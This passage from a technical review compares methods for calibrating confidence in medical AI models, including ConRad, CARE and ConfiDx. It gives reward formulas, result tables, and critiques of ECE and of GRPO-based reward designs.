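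The anchor term penalises distance from 50% to keep the model from collapsing to extreme values. The alignment term makes changes in confidence match changes in accuracy between versions. If a black image lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, confidence should also drop by 50 percentage points. The last term preserves the answers by keeping the probabilities of all other tokens close to the original model's.

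The researchers compared the method with SteerConf, which combines answers to prompts that encourage more or less caution, and ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence with a Brier loss on single outcomes. These are the results for MedGemma-4B:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | Original model | 70.5% | 0.146 | 0.219 | 0.628 |
| | SteerConf | 69.6% | 0.050 | 0.196 | 0.693 |
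| | ConfTuner | 69.3% | 0.074 | 0.194 | 0.708 |
| | New method | 80.5% | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | Original model | 45.5% | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.533 |
| | SteerConf | 46.2% | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.615 |
| | ConfTuner | 43.6% | 0.299 | 0.329 | 0.583 |
| | New method | 46.3% | 0.097 | 0.243 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | Original model | 23.8% | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.486 |
| | SteerConf | 23.8% | 0.487 | 0.448 | 0.501 |
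| | ConfTuner | 21.8% | 0.561 | 0.494 | 0.507 |
| | New method | 23.4% | 0.184 | 0.257 | 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, the new method had the worst ECE but by far the best AUROC. The researchers explain that the other methods keep most confidences near the average accuracy, which gives a low ECE but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

The new method's ECE comes mostly from underconfidence. Its mean confidence was 72% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones, or about 64% overall, while its accuracy was 80.5%. The anchor term probably caused this. For MedGemma, the researchers set λ to 0.2, so the anchor had four times the weight of the Brier term. With those two terms alone, the best confidence for an answer that is right 90% of the time would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%. Platt scaling could correct this underconfidence afterwards but could not raise SteerConf's AUROC, so the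 new method is the better starting point on this test despite its higher ECE.

The gains are less impressive on the two collections that the model had not seen in training. The new method's Brier scores there, 0.243 and 0.257, are close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would score, so much of the improvement came from making confidence less extreme. In a simulated clinic where the model made a recommendation only if its confidence was high enough, wrong recommendations on MedXpertQA fell from 76 to 25 per 100 patients. Its AUROC was 0.514, barely above chance, so the drop came from making fewer recommendations rather than from choosing the right cases.

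Removing the alignment term lowered AUROC on OmniMedVQA from 0.926 to 0.736. Removing the term that preserves answers lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 31.3% on PMC-VQA and from 23.4% to 12.1% on MedXpertQA. Direct Confidence Alignment had a similar but smaller side effect on Mistral.

### Reinforcement learning for confidence in radiology reports

ConRad, the method in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trains MedGemma-4B to add a confidence from 0 to 10 to its chest X-ray reports. The model writes a report and a confidence $p$, and an automatic grader called GREEN compares the report with the radiologist's and gives it a quality score $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is proportional to

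$$s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

This is the negative of log loss, so it is also a proper scoring rule. If $s$ is 0.7, the value is −0.61 at a confidence of 0.7 and −1.39 at 0.99. The researchers trained with GRPO on 3,000 X-ray studies and applied the loss only to the confidence tokens, so that training would not change the reports. In a second version, trained on 1,500 studies, the model rates each sentence, and the grader marks whether the radiologist's report supports that sentence.

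| Version | Training | ECE | Link between confidence and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | None | 0.642 | Correlation 0.136 |
| | SFT on quality scores | 0.206 | Correlation 0.160 |
| | ConRad | 0.106 | Correlation 0.431 |
| Each sentence | None | 0.438 | AUROC 0.558 |
| | SFT on sentence grades | 0.446 | AUROC 0.552 |
| | ConRad | 0.239 | AUROC 0.633 |

The main alternative to training the model to state its confidence was a small separate network that predicted report quality from MedGemma's internal activations. It came close to ConRad, with an ECE of 0.121 and a correlation of 0.372. ConRad also reduced ECE from 0.310 to 0.034 on X-rays from another collection.

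ECE somewhat overstates how well calibrated the report version is. The average quality score was only 0.25, so a model that always stated 25% would have an ECE near zero, which makes the correlation the more informative result. The confidence is a prediction of the GREEN score, not the probability that a report is free of errors. When three raters judged 50 reports, ConRad's confidence separated fully acceptable reports from the rest with an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.489 before training.

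The sentence version remained overconfident. The reference reports supported 42.1% of the 6,317 sentences it wrote, 56.0% of the 2,106 with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and 64.2% of the 53 with a confidence of 10. The researchers recommend flagging uncertain sentences for review, because discarding them would also have removed many correct findings.

GRPO may be part of the reason. It rescales the rewards within each group of outputs for the same case, which can remove information about the size of an error. Suppose half of a group gives a sentence 70% confidence and the other half gives it 99%. After rescaling by the group's standard deviation, the better confidence score receives +1 and the worse one −1, whether the sentence is right or wrong. If such sentences are right 70% of the time, 99% receives the higher reward on average, as it does in preference pairs judged by one outcome.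 In practice, each reward averages over several sentences, which should weaken the effect. Whole reports are less affected because their quality is scored on a scale rather than as right or wrong.

The shape of the reward matters too. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical image questions with SFT and then GRPO. Besides rewarding right answers, they added the model's confidence $C$ to the reward when an answer was right and subtracted half of it when the answer was wrong. If the model is right with probability $z$, the expected value of this addition is

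$$zC - 0.5(1-z)C = C(1.5z - 0.5)$$

This increases with $C$ whenever $z$ is above one third, so the reward is highest at full confidence even for an answer that is right only 40% of the time. CATTO's calibration term has a similar flaw.

CARE had a lower ECE than six other medical models on all three of its tests. On VQA-RAD, its accuracy was 76.7% and its ECE was 0.202. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence was the sum of the two, about 97%. The same calculation gives 99% on SLAKE and 98% on PathVQA. The lower ECE therefore seems to come from higher accuracy, although Du and colleagues conclude that the reward aligned confidence with correctness.

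### Recognising that evidence is missing

In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise when a patient's notes don't support a firm diagnosis. They collected official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. For each hospital note, a group of AI agents marked the evidence that met the criteria, and experts checked the agents' work. The researchers then hid some of the evidence in half of the notes and labelled those notes uncertain.

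ConfiDx is a set of four models with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 17,057 notes. Each model learned to name the disease, explain the diagnosis, judge whether the evidence was complete, and explain what was missing. The loss used cross-entropy for the diagnosis and the judgement of completeness, and a score for how well the explanations matched the reference points.

Before training, the best model scored 0.057 for accuracy in recognising uncertainty and 0.102 for F1. After training, the best scores were 0.658 and 0.709. The accuracy appears to be the share of incomplete notes that the model flagged, because otherwise a model that flagged nothing would have scored 0.5. On that reading, about 77% of the trained model's flags were right, compared with about half, or chance level, before training. Average accuracy on this task was 0.471 for six diseases left out of training and 0.497 for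 notes from a hospital in Minnesota.

In a separate test on 20 published case reports, Zhou and colleagues gave every model the true diagnosis and its criteria and asked whether the evidence was sufficient. The ConfiDx models answered correctly for 16 to 18 reports, while five larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did so for 9 to 13. Clinicians who saw ConfiDx's output scored 10.7% higher at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% higher at explaining it, although their diagnoses barely improved.

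Unlike a confidence score, ConfiDx can show a doctor which finding is missing. But the most likely diagnosis can be right even when a note does not meet the diagnostic criteria, and a complete note can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. On the six diseases left out of training, ConfiDx was right only 26% to 29% of the time. Zhou and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unknown whether the model was less confident in its wrong diagnoses.

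### Requirements and results compared

Each study used its own tasks and its own definition of confidence, so a lower ECE in one study doesn't show that its method is better than another's.

| Method | Labels | Model weights | Extra computation | Main improvement | DPO as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Questions with known answers | Unchanged | Almost none | ECE | No |
| Platt scaling with a hallucination score | 100 to 200 known answers | Unchanged | 20 sampled answers per new question | ECE and, on open-ended questions, AUROC | No |
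| CURA | Outcomes of 142,000 to 323,000 hospital stays | Retrained | Second training stage and a search for similar patients | Brier score and false reassurance | No |
| OmniMed-Jev | Labelled images | Retrained, with an added component | Training in two stages | Calibration of decisions | No |
| Brier loss with altered images and options | 4,000 image questions | Retrained | 40 sampled answers per training question | AUROC on familiar questions, ECE on unfamiliar ones | No |
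| ConRad | 1,500 to 3,000 reference reports | Retrained | Reinforcement learning with an automatic grader | ECE and the link between confidence and quality | No |
| CARE | Image questions with known answers | Retrained | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Accuracy, and ECE as a result | No |
| ConfiDx | 17,057 annotated notes | Retrained | Fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model | Recognition of missing evidence | No |
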